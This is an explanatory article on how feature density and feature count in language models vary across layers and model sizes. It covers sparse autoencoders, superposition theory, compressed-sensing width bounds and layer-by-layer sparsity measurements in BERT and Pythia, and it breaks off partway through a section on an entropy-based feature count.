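# How feature density and feature count vary across layers and model sizes

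## Features, dictionaries and the two quantities measured

Feature count is the number of separate properties of the input, or features, that one layer of a neural network represents. Feature density is how often a typical feature is active. Both matter to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, because of the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which works only if few of them are active at once. Researchers have to measure whether this condition holds equally well across layers and model sizes. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and much of it from sparse autoencoders, whose settings affect the measurements.

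### Layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Studies of this subject often use Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 26 layers in the 2-billion-parameter version and 42 in the 9-billion version.

Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back down. Both sublayers add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model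 converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A feature count in the residual stream differs from a count in an MLP's output because each layer adds to the stream. Whatever layer 2 writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the stream at layer 20 can hold old features along with new ones, while the output of layer 20's MLP holds only what that sublayer contributes.

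### Features as directions

A feature, in the sense used here, is a property of the input that the network is hypothesised to represent as a direction in its activations. On this view the activation vector x on a given token is approximately a weighted sum,

x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_d g_d,

where each g is the direction of one feature, each a is the strength of that feature on this token, and nearly all the a's are zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an illustration: its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

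A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does harm only when overlapping features are active together. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, both are active on 1 token in 10,000. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) state in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that unless features are rarely active (high sparsity), interference cancels the benefit of representing extra features. Small networks trained on synthetic features behave the same way.

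*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions must overlap, and some single decoder must still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This can happen without superposition, although people often cite it as evidence. In the survey's example, rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Neither condition is easy to check in a trained network, because nobody has a list of its features.

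### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to produce that list. It is a second, much simpler network, trained on activations collected from one site in the language model, and it learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

f = σ(Ex + b) (the encoder)

x̂ = Df + c (the decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most entries of the output f to zero. The decoder multiplies f by D, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and adds another bias to give the reconstruction x̂. Each entry of f, with its column in D, is called a latent rather than a feature, because what the SAE has learned may not match the features the network is thought to have.

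Training a dictionary only for accurate reconstruction would leave every latent active all the time, so training must also push latents towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero (a function called ReLU) and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f, the L1 penalty. This works, but it also shrinks the values of the active latents. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries on each token, so whoever trains them chooses the number of active latents. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it counts as off, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

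*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, the largest open collection of its time. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model, with SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer. The release also includes a set of transcoders, which have the same form as SAEs but predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input.

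Two measures describe how faithful a reconstruction is. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than the constant guess. Delta loss instead measures how much the language model's next-token prediction error rises when the experimenter replaces x with x̂ at the chosen site and runs the remaining layers from there.

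FVU and delta loss do not always move together. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU at the three sites in a layer, but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that one sublayer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error there has little effect on later layers, whereas everything downstream depends on the stream itself. Shi and colleagues give a starker example, from work by Braun and colleagues in 2024, in which activations vary a great deal along a single direction. An SAE trained on squared error used 593 latents for the cluster around that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output, with some weight on later activations, used two. Scrambling the direction after the first token hardly changed the model's predictions.

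### Count and density

The rest of the subject depends on keeping two unknowns separate. One is how many features a layer holds, which is d in the sum above. The other is how many of those features are active on a single token. A layer could hold a million features with thirty active on a token, or five thousand with three hundred active.

The SAE offers an apparent counterpart to each. Dictionary width, the number of latents, looks like the count. L0, the average number of latents active on one token, looks like the number in use. From these comes a third figure, the firing frequency (or density) of a latent, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. Imagine a table with a row for every token and a column for every latent, and a tick wherever a latent is active. Counting ticks by row gives L0 per token, and counting them by column gives the firing frequencies. The total is the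 same either way, so

mean firing frequency = L0 / width.

The mean firing frequency of a dictionary's latents equals its L0 divided by the number of latents, however good or bad the dictionary is. Suppose two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model both have an L0 of 100. The mean firing frequency is about 0.6% with 16,384 latents and about 0.04% with 262,144. The features look sixteen times sparser in the larger SAE, although the network is the same.

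| Width | L0 = 50 | L0 = 100 | L0 = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31% | 0.61% | 1.22% |
| 65,536 | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.31% |
| 262,144 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

The table also shows the opposite trap: 0.31% appears twice, for dictionaries that differ fourfold in both width and L0.

Lieberum and colleagues observed this effect in SAEs they trained at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs had widths from 16,384 to 524,288 and the same sparsity penalty, which left L0 at around 50. They measured firing frequencies over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In wider SAEs, most latents fired less often, but a cluster of very frequent latents stayed at the same frequencies. The mean frequency does not show such clusters. If 50 latents in a 16,384-wide dictionary were active on every token, they would supply half of an L0 of 100, and the other latents would be active on about 0.3% of tokens on average.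 Researchers call these very frequent latents dense, often defining them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Why neither number describes the network by itself

Researchers choose a dictionary's width, meaning the number of latents it contains. Cunningham and colleagues set it to a multiple R of the activation's dimension, and in one of their main comparisons R was 2. Shi and colleagues cite a far larger dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million ever fired. Even the number of latents that fire is not a count of features, since a wider dictionary may split one broad latent into several narrow ones. The Gemma Scope collection holds more than 30 million latents in total, and its developers warn that many probably overlap.

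Researchers also choose L0, directly in TopK SAEs and through the penalty in other designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that missing it corrupts the dictionary, whereas researchers usually treat it as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no correct value. They built artificial activations from known features, so they knew the true average number active. In the smallest case there were five features, each active 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but held its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and its latents began to absorb pieces of other features that tended to occur alongside their own. In a larger version, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE restricted to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73 by mixing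 features, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same restriction. Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, though many latents remained intact.

They propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. Latents that mix features resemble one another, so the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions should be lowest near the true L0. This held in the artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 their method selected also gave the best performance on tests that predict labelled properties from a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

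If this is right, an L0 found by such a search is evidence about the layer and could be used to compare layers. The L0 of an ordinary published dictionary still can't be used this way, because it reflects whatever penalty its makers preferred. The search may not have a single answer, however. The two artificial cases above have fewer features than dimensions (5 in 20, and 50 in 100), so they involve no superposition. Shi and colleagues report that in a 2026 audit by Chanin, which used a harder artificial benchmark, the L0 that best recovered the feature directions differed from the L0 that best recovered when the features fire.

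Width, L0 and fidelity have to be read together, because a wider dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0, and allowing more active latents generally improves reconstruction at the same width. Comparing two layers or two models requires fixing at least one of the three, and comparing them by a single number requires fixing two. An experimenter can give both layers the same width, adjust the penalty until FVU matches, and see which layer needs more active latents, or match width and L0 and see which layer is reconstructed worse. If only width is fixed, each layer has a curve of fidelity against L0, and the ranking is clear only if the curves do not cross.

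Comparisons also have to use the same text. Delta loss for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, for example, was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

### The expected pattern across depth

Most discussion of layers starts from the idea that early layers handle tokens and short phrases, middle layers handle abstract properties of the text, and late layers prepare the next output. (Early, middle and late mean rough thirds of a model's depth, so that models with different numbers of layers can be compared.) This idea comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which examined individual neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers. One early neuron fires at the end of "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" plus "ing", and others fire on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. A neuron from the middle layers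 fires on numbers only when they count people. One in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", the next piece of a word such as "stragglers".

These findings are best treated as a hypothesis, and the authors themselves called them "very preliminary". They did not sample neurons systematically, and they had altered the models' activation function to make neurons easier to interpret, so the neurons shown may not be typical of ordinary transformers.

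Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) later refined this three-stage account in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models usually kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, but removing the first layer was catastrophic. The researchers proposed four stages, splitting the late part into one stage that assembles candidate predictions and another that sharpens them by removing features no longer needed. They too called this a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries and stages that can run at the same time.

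The evidence is strongest for the early stage. In January 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* still presented detokenization, the joining of fragments into words and phrases, as a hypothesis. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) then traced a mechanism for it on English text in twelve models. A few attention heads in layer 1 pass a weak signal from the preceding fragment to the last one, and that layer's MLP combines the two. Detokenization was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers, which is about two to ten layers in a 32-layer model. How far it extended depended on how the model encodes word order, not on its size. Early layers at the same fraction of depth can therefore do quite different work in two models.

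This picture describes what features represent but doesn't determine how dense they are. Each token belongs to one word in one language, so early features for specific words should rarely be active on the same token. In the middle layers, features for French, legal text, the past tense and companies can all be active on one token, which would make those layers denser. But a feature for a comma or a common word would be active far more often than one for clauses describing music, which would make the early layers denser. Late layers have to predict a single next token, which might suggest few active features, but the residual stream there still carries anything earlier layers wrote that hasn't been removed.

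## How sparse a layer must be in theory

Researchers have used two theoretical approaches to estimate how few features must be active at once for superposition to work. Some train small networks on invented features, so they know what the layer should contain. Others prove how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover its features. Width here means n, the number of dimensions in the layer's activation vector, not the number of latents in a dictionary. The layer holds m features (called d in the earlier sum), of which k are active on one token.

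### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of feature values through a narrow layer and restore it on the other side. Each input x has one entry per feature. An entry is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so p is the feature's density. The network computes

h = Wx (compression)

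x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) (readback)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adding a bias, and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenters label important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features represented depends on their density, p. When every feature is always active, the two most important ones get perpendicular directions and the other three are not represented. At a density of 20%, four features are represented, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, all five are represented, and their directions form a pentagon.

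Two terms in the training loss explain how many features a layer represents. One falls as the layer represents more features, and the other rises as the features' directions overlap. In a linear network, the increase in the second term always cancels the gain from an extra feature, so the layer never represents more features than it has dimensions. A ReLU changes this balance by removing negative interference.

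Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two on/off features in one dimension. Feature 1 points in the direction +1 and feature 2 in the direction −1, so the layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. If only feature 1 is active, h is 1. The readback for feature 1 gives 1, and the readback for feature 2 gives −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. The scheme fails only when both are active: they cancel, and the network reads both as absent. This happens with probability p² and costs 2p² in expected squared error. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as 0 costs p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 1% it is better by a factor of 50. (A network that guesses the dropped feature's average instead does a little better, which moves the crossover to 1/3.)

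A dense feature gets either its own dimension or none, because two features that are both active most of the time can't be represented accurately in a shared dimension. The network's error is lower if it stores the more important feature exactly and outputs the average value of the other.

The ReLU is essential here because the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the two features become. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term non-linear superposition for features like these, which only a non-linear decoder can recover.

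A feature's density also affects how its neighbours are arranged. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features with a density of 5%, which form a regular pentagon, and changed the density of one. The other four moved away from it when it became denser and towards it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the other four collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature was no longer represented. So the number of features a layer can represent depends on how density is distributed among them, and can differ between two layers with the same average density.

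Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions, equally important features and three random starts for each setting. With 40 features, 26% remained unshared at a density of 70%, and 2% at a density of 40%. With 80 or 160 features, all remained unshared at 70%, about half at 40%, and none at 20%. The "unshared" features must include some that the network had nearly erased, because 20 dimensions can't give 160 features one each, and Bal's measure gives nearly erased features the same score as features with their own dimension. Bal also found that rare features can falsely appear to be in superposition when training is too short. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, no features need to share a dimension, but 82% of features at a density of 1% seemed to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features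 appear in few training batches, so the network had not finished learning them at 1,500 steps.

A density of 20% is very high for a feature of language, twice the usual threshold for a dense latent. But the toy networks have few features, and in many of their arrangements each feature overlaps with only a few others. In a layer where each direction overlaps slightly with hundreds of thousands of others, the total interference, which depends on k, matters more than any single overlap.

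### The width each decoder needs

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long, mostly zero vector from a short one. Suppose a decoder knows all m feature directions. Many combinations of features could have produced the activation it sees. Sparse optimisation searches through them for the one whose values have the smallest total size. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical result: with suitable directions (random ones work), a width of order

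k ln(m/k)

is enough for this search to recover every combination of k active features exactly.

A transformer layer doesn't run such a search in one step. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a simple function to it. The main theorems by Garg and colleagues cover this kind of readout, in which each feature has a direction a and a fixed probe b. The reading for feature i is

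ẑᵢ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the z's are the true feature values, between −1 and 1, and the sum runs over the other active features. The first term is the signal and the second is interference. In the worst case all the overlaps push the reading the same way, so k overlaps of size ε/k add up to an error of ε. To keep the error below ε for every possible combination, the overlaps must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in n dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√n, and the largest overlap among m of them is somewhat bigger. A width of order k² ln m is therefore enough, for a fixed ε.

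Their harder result is that no choice of directions and probes does much better. Below a width of order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), some probe must overlap too strongly with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together makes the probe's reading inaccurate. A bias and a ReLU don't change this scaling for on/off features, because an increasing function can't reverse the order of two readings. The toy network's ReLU helped because its training loss averages over inputs, most of which had few active features, whereas the theorem requires accuracy on every combination.

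That demand may be much stricter than what a language model needs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of active features and asks how often a linear readout fails when the directions are random. Some overlaps raise the reading and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. The interference therefore grows with √k instead of k, and a width of order k ln m is enough with high probability. Vompa says networks typically operate in this regime, but the theorem covers directions drawn uniformly at random, and training doesn't choose directions that way.

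The table evaluates each expression for 262,144 features with 100 active, leaving out all constants.

| Decoder | Guarantee | Width, up to a constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination, exactly | k ln(m/k) | 790 |
| Linear readout (Vompa) | One combination, with high probability | k ln m | 1,250 |
| Linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | Every combination, within ε | At least (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), at most k² ln m | 17,000 to 125,000 |

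### An example with Gemma 3

For comparison, Google's Gemma 3 models have residual streams of 640 to 5,376 dimensions. In this example, k² alone is 10,000, which is below the range in the last row because it leaves out the logarithms.

The last column below, calculated separately, gives the number of absent features whose reading would exceed 0.5, halfway between absent (0) and present (1). The calculation assumes random directions and k = 100 active features, all with a value of 1, so the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/n).

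| Model | Width n | n ÷ k ln(m/k) | n ÷ k² | Absent features read as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 27,000 |
| 1B | 1,152 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 12,000 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 1,500 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 4.9 | 0.38 | 250 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 6.8 | 0.54 | 30 |

The smallest model falls just short of the sparse-optimisation figure and the others exceed it. None reaches k², though the largest reaches more than half that value.

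This is an order-of-magnitude test at best, because "of order" hides a constant that could change whether any of these models passes. Vompa's bound, which states its constants, shows how much they matter. With an error tolerance of 0.5, a failure probability of 1% and no noise, it requires about 14,000 dimensions, eleven times the bare k ln m. The random construction by Garg and colleagues would need about 2 million at the same tolerance, which is useless here because 262,144 dimensions would give every feature its own. Their lower bound isn't proved for this case, because its condition would require a tolerance above 4.4 for features whose values never exceed 1. Their paper also focuses mainly on k of order ln m, and ln m is only 12.5 here.

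The false readings in the last column are probably more informative than the ratios. In a 270M-sized layer with random directions, a simple threshold would pick up 27,000 false features along with the 100 active ones. In a 27B-sized layer, it would pick up about 30 false ones. If a small model does hold this many features with 100 active, it needs a better arrangement than random directions, a better decoder than a threshold, or a high tolerance for errors.

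### Why computing costs more than storing

These bounds concern storage, meaning whether a feature's value can be read back from the layer. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "the word is *bank* and the text is about rivers". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this computation takes far more width than storage.

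They consider a network that computes m′ logical combinations at once, each an AND of two input features, with only a couple of inputs active at a time. Their lower bound comes from counting. There are a great many ways to choose which pairs to combine, and specifying one of them takes on the order of m′ ln m′ bits. That information has to sit in the network's weights. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, and if each carries a fixed number of bits, then n² must be at least of order m′ ln m′. So

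n ≥ order √(m′ ln m′).

Merely representing the outputs can take as little as order ln m′. For 262,144 outputs, the expression in the lower bound is about 1,800, while ln m′ is about 12.5. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the lower bound, so the gap is not due to a weak proof.

A layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/ln n features. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 63,000 for a width of 640 and 3.4 million for a width of 5,376. The limit applies to an architecture that could implement any of the possible combinations by changing its weights. A network that computes only one unusually regular set of combinations might need fewer neurons.

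A single MLP can add only as many features as it can compute, which is another reason not to expect its output to have the same feature count as the residual stream. The resources needed for computation may also rise steeply with density. When Adler and Shavit extend their construction from a few active inputs to v of them, the resources it needs grow by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·ln m. At v = 100, v·2ᵛ alone is about 10³². This is an upper bound for one construction, so it doesn't prove that dense layers can't compute, but the theory has no efficient method for them.

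### What the theory predicts for depth and size

None of these formulas includes a layer's position as a variable. The residual stream has the same width throughout a model, so two layers can differ only in how many features they hold, how many of those are active, how the feature directions are arranged, and how much error later layers tolerate.

k matters far more than m. In the example, quadrupling m to about a million raises k ln(m/k) by 18%, while doubling k raises it by 82% and quadruples k². Suppose one layer is exactly full with 262,144 features, 100 of them active. Under the sparse-optimisation bound, a layer of the same width with 200 active features has room for only 10,240 features in total. Any constant in the bound cancels out of this comparison. If layers are near their limit, which nobody has shown, a layer with more active features should therefore hold fewer features in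 total or suffer more interference.

The theory doesn't predict which layers will be most crowded. If features accumulate in the residual stream faster than later layers remove them, k rises with depth and the late layers are the most crowded. Elhage and colleagues mention two observations that suggest different trends. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of neurons responding to several unrelated things rises with depth, which fits the idea that abstract visual features are rarer than simple ones. In transformer language models, they found that neurons in the first MLP layer respond to an extreme mix of unrelated things. They explain this by rarity too, since a feature for the German word "die" is active on very few tokens. The theory is therefore compatible with both a rise with depth and an early peak, so predicting how crowding changes with depth requires an independent measurement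 of density at each layer.

The prediction for model size is more definite. A wider model can tolerate more active features, though how many more depends on the decoder. Width grows 8.4 times from Gemma 3 270M to 27B. Under the bounds that are linear in k, the tolerable number of active features grows by about the same factor, ignoring logarithms. Under the worst-case bound for a linear readout, it grows with the square root of the width, or about 2.9 times. Shi and colleagues also describe a toy-model argument in which loss falls as 1/n.

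A layer can store exponentially many features only if k stays fixed as m grows, so that each added feature makes the average feature rarer. If the average density stays the same, k grows in proportion to m. Elhage and colleagues substitute k = pm into the compressed-sensing bound and get a required width of order −mp ln p, which is proportional to m at fixed p. Doubling the width of their toy networks likewise doubled the number of features learned. Whether larger language models hold disproportionately more features therefore depends on whether the extra features are rarer.

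### Assumptions that real layers may break

The most doubtful assumption is that features are independent. In real text, features for French, French place names and French punctuation are active together. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks give correlated features perpendicular directions if there is room and similar directions if there isn't, and merge them into one feature when there is even less room. Features that never occur together get opposite directions, where they interfere little with each other. Correlation can therefore let a layer hold more or fewer features than the formulas suggest. Shi and colleagues also review toy networks in which overlap between correlated features improves reconstruction, because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

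Correlation also changes how much k varies between tokens. If 262,144 independent features average 100 active per token, almost every token has between 70 and 130. If features activate in groups, many tokens could have 20 active and some 500, with the same average. Guarantees that hold for every combination of active features depend on the largest k that occurs in a layer, so two layers with the same average may need quite different widths.

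Nobody knows k for a real layer, and the L0 of an ordinary dictionary can't be used in its place. Compressed sensing also assumes that the feature directions are known, which they aren't. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic and turns to methods that learn the directions and feature values together. The width bounds above don't cover this harder problem.

Finally, a network may decode features differently from an SAE. Vompa points out that a standard SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a simple function, so it faces the limits of a linear readout. A transformer could in principle use several layers to carry out something closer to sparse optimisation. It could then use features packed too tightly for an SAE to separate, and the SAE would undercount features most in the layers where the most features are active.

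## Layer-by-layer measurements in small language models

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, estimated how many features are active at once in each layer of four small BERT models. The number was lowest in the first and last layers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated something closer to a feature count in Pythia-70M and found that it was highest in the second of six layers. Both results suggest a rise and fall with depth, but the studies estimated different quantities and both have serious weaknesses. Other researchers have found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them, also often peaks in the early or middle layers, although this dimension is not a feature count.

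### Estimating how many features are active

Earlier studies had judged dictionaries mainly by whether people could interpret the latents. That is weak evidence that activations really are sums of a few directions, so Deng and colleagues looked for numbers that would test the idea. They used sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE that has no encoder. It takes n activation vectors, arranged as the columns of a matrix X, and looks for a dictionary Φ and a table of non-negative coefficients α that minimise

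L = (1/n)(‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, whose strength λ the researchers choose. Every dictionary direction has length 1, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Training alternates between adjusting the dictionary by gradient descent, with the coefficients fixed, and recomputing the coefficients with a greedy search. For each activation, the search picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with it, sets the coefficient to that dot product minus λ/2, and subtracts the latent's contribution. It repeats this on the remainder until the next coefficient would be zero or negative. An SAE encoder computes all its latents in one step, but this search removes each latent's interference before looking for the next, so the limits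 on linear readouts don't apply to it directly.

The obvious measure of sparsity is the average number of non-zero coefficients, which is L0. Deng and colleagues compared it with three others. One was the final value of L, which changes when the activations are rescaled and so can't be compared between layers. The other two were the average coefficient norm,

S_p = ‖α‖_p^p / ‖α‖_∞^p,

and the normalised loss,

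L_norm = L / (λ‖α‖_∞).

Here ‖α‖_∞ is the largest coefficient on an activation, averaged over activations. The researchers usually set p to 1, which makes S₁ the average sum of the coefficients divided by the average largest one. If all active features are equally strong, S₁ equals their number; otherwise, weaker features count for less. Suppose an activation has coefficients of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Its L0 is 4 and its S₁ is 8/4 = 2. Ten more features with coefficients of 0.1 would raise L0 to 14 but S₁ only to 2.25.

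Dividing each term of L by λ‖α‖_∞ shows how the last two measures are related:

L_norm = S₁ + (mean squared error) / (λ‖α‖_∞).

The normalised loss is S₁ plus a penalty for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Deng and colleagues preferred this loss because it was more stable when they changed the settings.

### Tests on artificial data

The measures were checked on artificial activations with 256 dimensions and 1,024 random feature directions. An average of *a* features were active at a time, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Since the average strength was 0.5, the correct strength-weighted count was about *a*/2.

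S₁ and the normalised loss followed the correct value up to about 20 and then levelled off. In this test, they could therefore track up to about 40 active features out of 1,024, a density of about 4%. L0 was too high. The ceiling of about 20 fell to about 16 when the researchers doubled the dictionary from 2,048 to 4,096 latents, and rose to about 32 when they doubled the number of true features.

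A second test checked whether the measures could tell sparse data from three non-sparse datasets: Gaussian noise, noise with occasional very large values, and vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. S₁ and the normalised loss separated the sparse data from all three, but L0 failed on the noise with large values and the final loss failed on the Gaussian noise. With only 64 dimensions, even the better measures had trouble telling data with 20 active features from non-sparse data. Deng and colleagues warn that the measures may get worse in strong superposition, where features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of many random directions start to look Gaussian.

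### Results for embeddings

Deng and colleagues then studied token embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. The embeddings came from four BERT models, three models trained on simple children's stories (TinyStories), and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The dictionaries had eight latents per dimension and explained over 90% of the variance. In GPT-2, the strongest latents for "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

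For every model, the normalised loss was far below its value for Gaussian noise and within the range that had proved reliable on artificial data. The loss rose with the embedding dimension n, but more slowly than n. If the loss tracks the number of active features k, then k/n falls as n grows. Under the bounds that are linear in k, larger models would then have more room per active feature, at least in their embeddings.

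This comparison doesn't measure how often features occur in text, because it weights every vocabulary entry equally, whether it is "the" or a token that rarely appears. The dictionaries also grew with the embeddings, so part of the change may come from dictionary width.

### Results for the layers of BERT

To compare layers, the researchers ran the four BERT models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and trained a dictionary on each layer, with 16 latents per dimension. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. The number of active features rose with depth, then fell in the last layers. All layers were sparse by the normalised loss, and S₁ showed a similar pattern.

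This result is less certain because of how Deng and colleagues set the penalty λ. On artificial data, the best λ was about a tenth of the largest coefficient, and they adjusted λ to match that ratio for each dataset where they could. They lacked the computing power to do this for every BERT layer, so they trained all the dictionaries with λ = 0.1 and then recomputed the coefficients with a smaller λ, which varied between models but not between layers of the same model.

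| Model | Layers | Width | λ for the final coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Tiny | 2 | 128 | 0.0027 |
| BERT Mini | 4 | 256 | 0.0037 |
| BERT Small | 4 | 512 | 0.0047 |
| BERT Medium | 8 | 512 | 0.01 |

BERT Small and BERT Medium have the same width, but the penalty for Medium was more than twice as large. A difference in sparsity between them could come from the models or from the penalty, so these results can't show how density changes with model size. The final penalties were also 10 to 37 times weaker than the one used in training, which lets more latents become active than during training.

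A fixed penalty can also distort comparisons between layers of one model. Doubling every activation while keeping λ constant has the same effect on sparsity as halving λ. If the middle layers had larger activations, they would appear denser even if their features were as sparse as those in other layers. BERT rescales its activations after each sublayer, which limits such differences, but the rescaling includes learned factors that can vary by layer.

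Reconstruction quality also affects the normalised loss. Deng and colleagues chose the penalties so that every dictionary explained at least 98% of the variance, but even the remaining variance of up to 2% can change the normalised loss noticeably. If 20 equally strong features have perpendicular directions and λ is a tenth of their strength, an unexplained variance of 2% adds 4 to the normalised loss, while 0.5% adds 1. Two layers with the same 20 active features could therefore differ by 3. This can't be the whole explanation for the hump, because S₁ has no error term and gave a similar pattern.

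The ceiling on the measures is less of a problem for the shape of the curve. It could hide a difference between two dense layers, but it can't by itself make a middle layer look denser than the last one.

A more basic limit is the small number of layers. BERT Tiny has only two, so its curve has a single point between the embeddings and the last layer, and BERT Medium has only eight. Deng and colleagues compared their results with artificial data but didn't repeat the measurement on an untrained BERT.

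### Why the last layers of BERT might be sparse

Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect many high-level features, and that the last layers keep only those needed to predict the next token. However, BERT's developers trained it to fill in tokens hidden at random positions in a sentence, using the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token.

The explanation could be adapted to BERT, since filling in a hidden token also requires choosing one token. But another explanation fits BERT's training at least as well. When a token isn't hidden, the input already contains the answer, and the simplest thing for the last layers to do is return to a representation of that token. The embeddings, which represent single tokens, were the sparsest layer, so the last layers should become sparser if they become more like the embeddings.

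*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports related evidence from ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The intrinsic dimension of the models' activations changed greatly in the middle layers and returned to roughly its input value in the last layers. The paper attributes this return to the training objective.

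The two explanations lead to different predictions for a model such as GPT-2. Its last layers have to represent the next token instead of the current one, so if late sparsity comes from a return to representing the input, GPT-2 might not show it. Deng and colleagues measured the embeddings of GPT-style models but not their later layers, so their BERT result shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next-token models that provide most of the evidence on feature density.

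### An entropy-based feature count

Bereska and colleagues start from an SAE and ask how evenly a layer spreads its activation over the latents. They run the language model on many texts and add up the activation of each latent i over all tokens. Dividing by the total for all latents gives its share:

pᵢ = Σ_s |z_{i,s}| / Σⱼ Σ_s |z_{j,s}|,

where z_{i,s} is the activation of latent i on token s. They then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares and take its exponential:

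H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = e^H.

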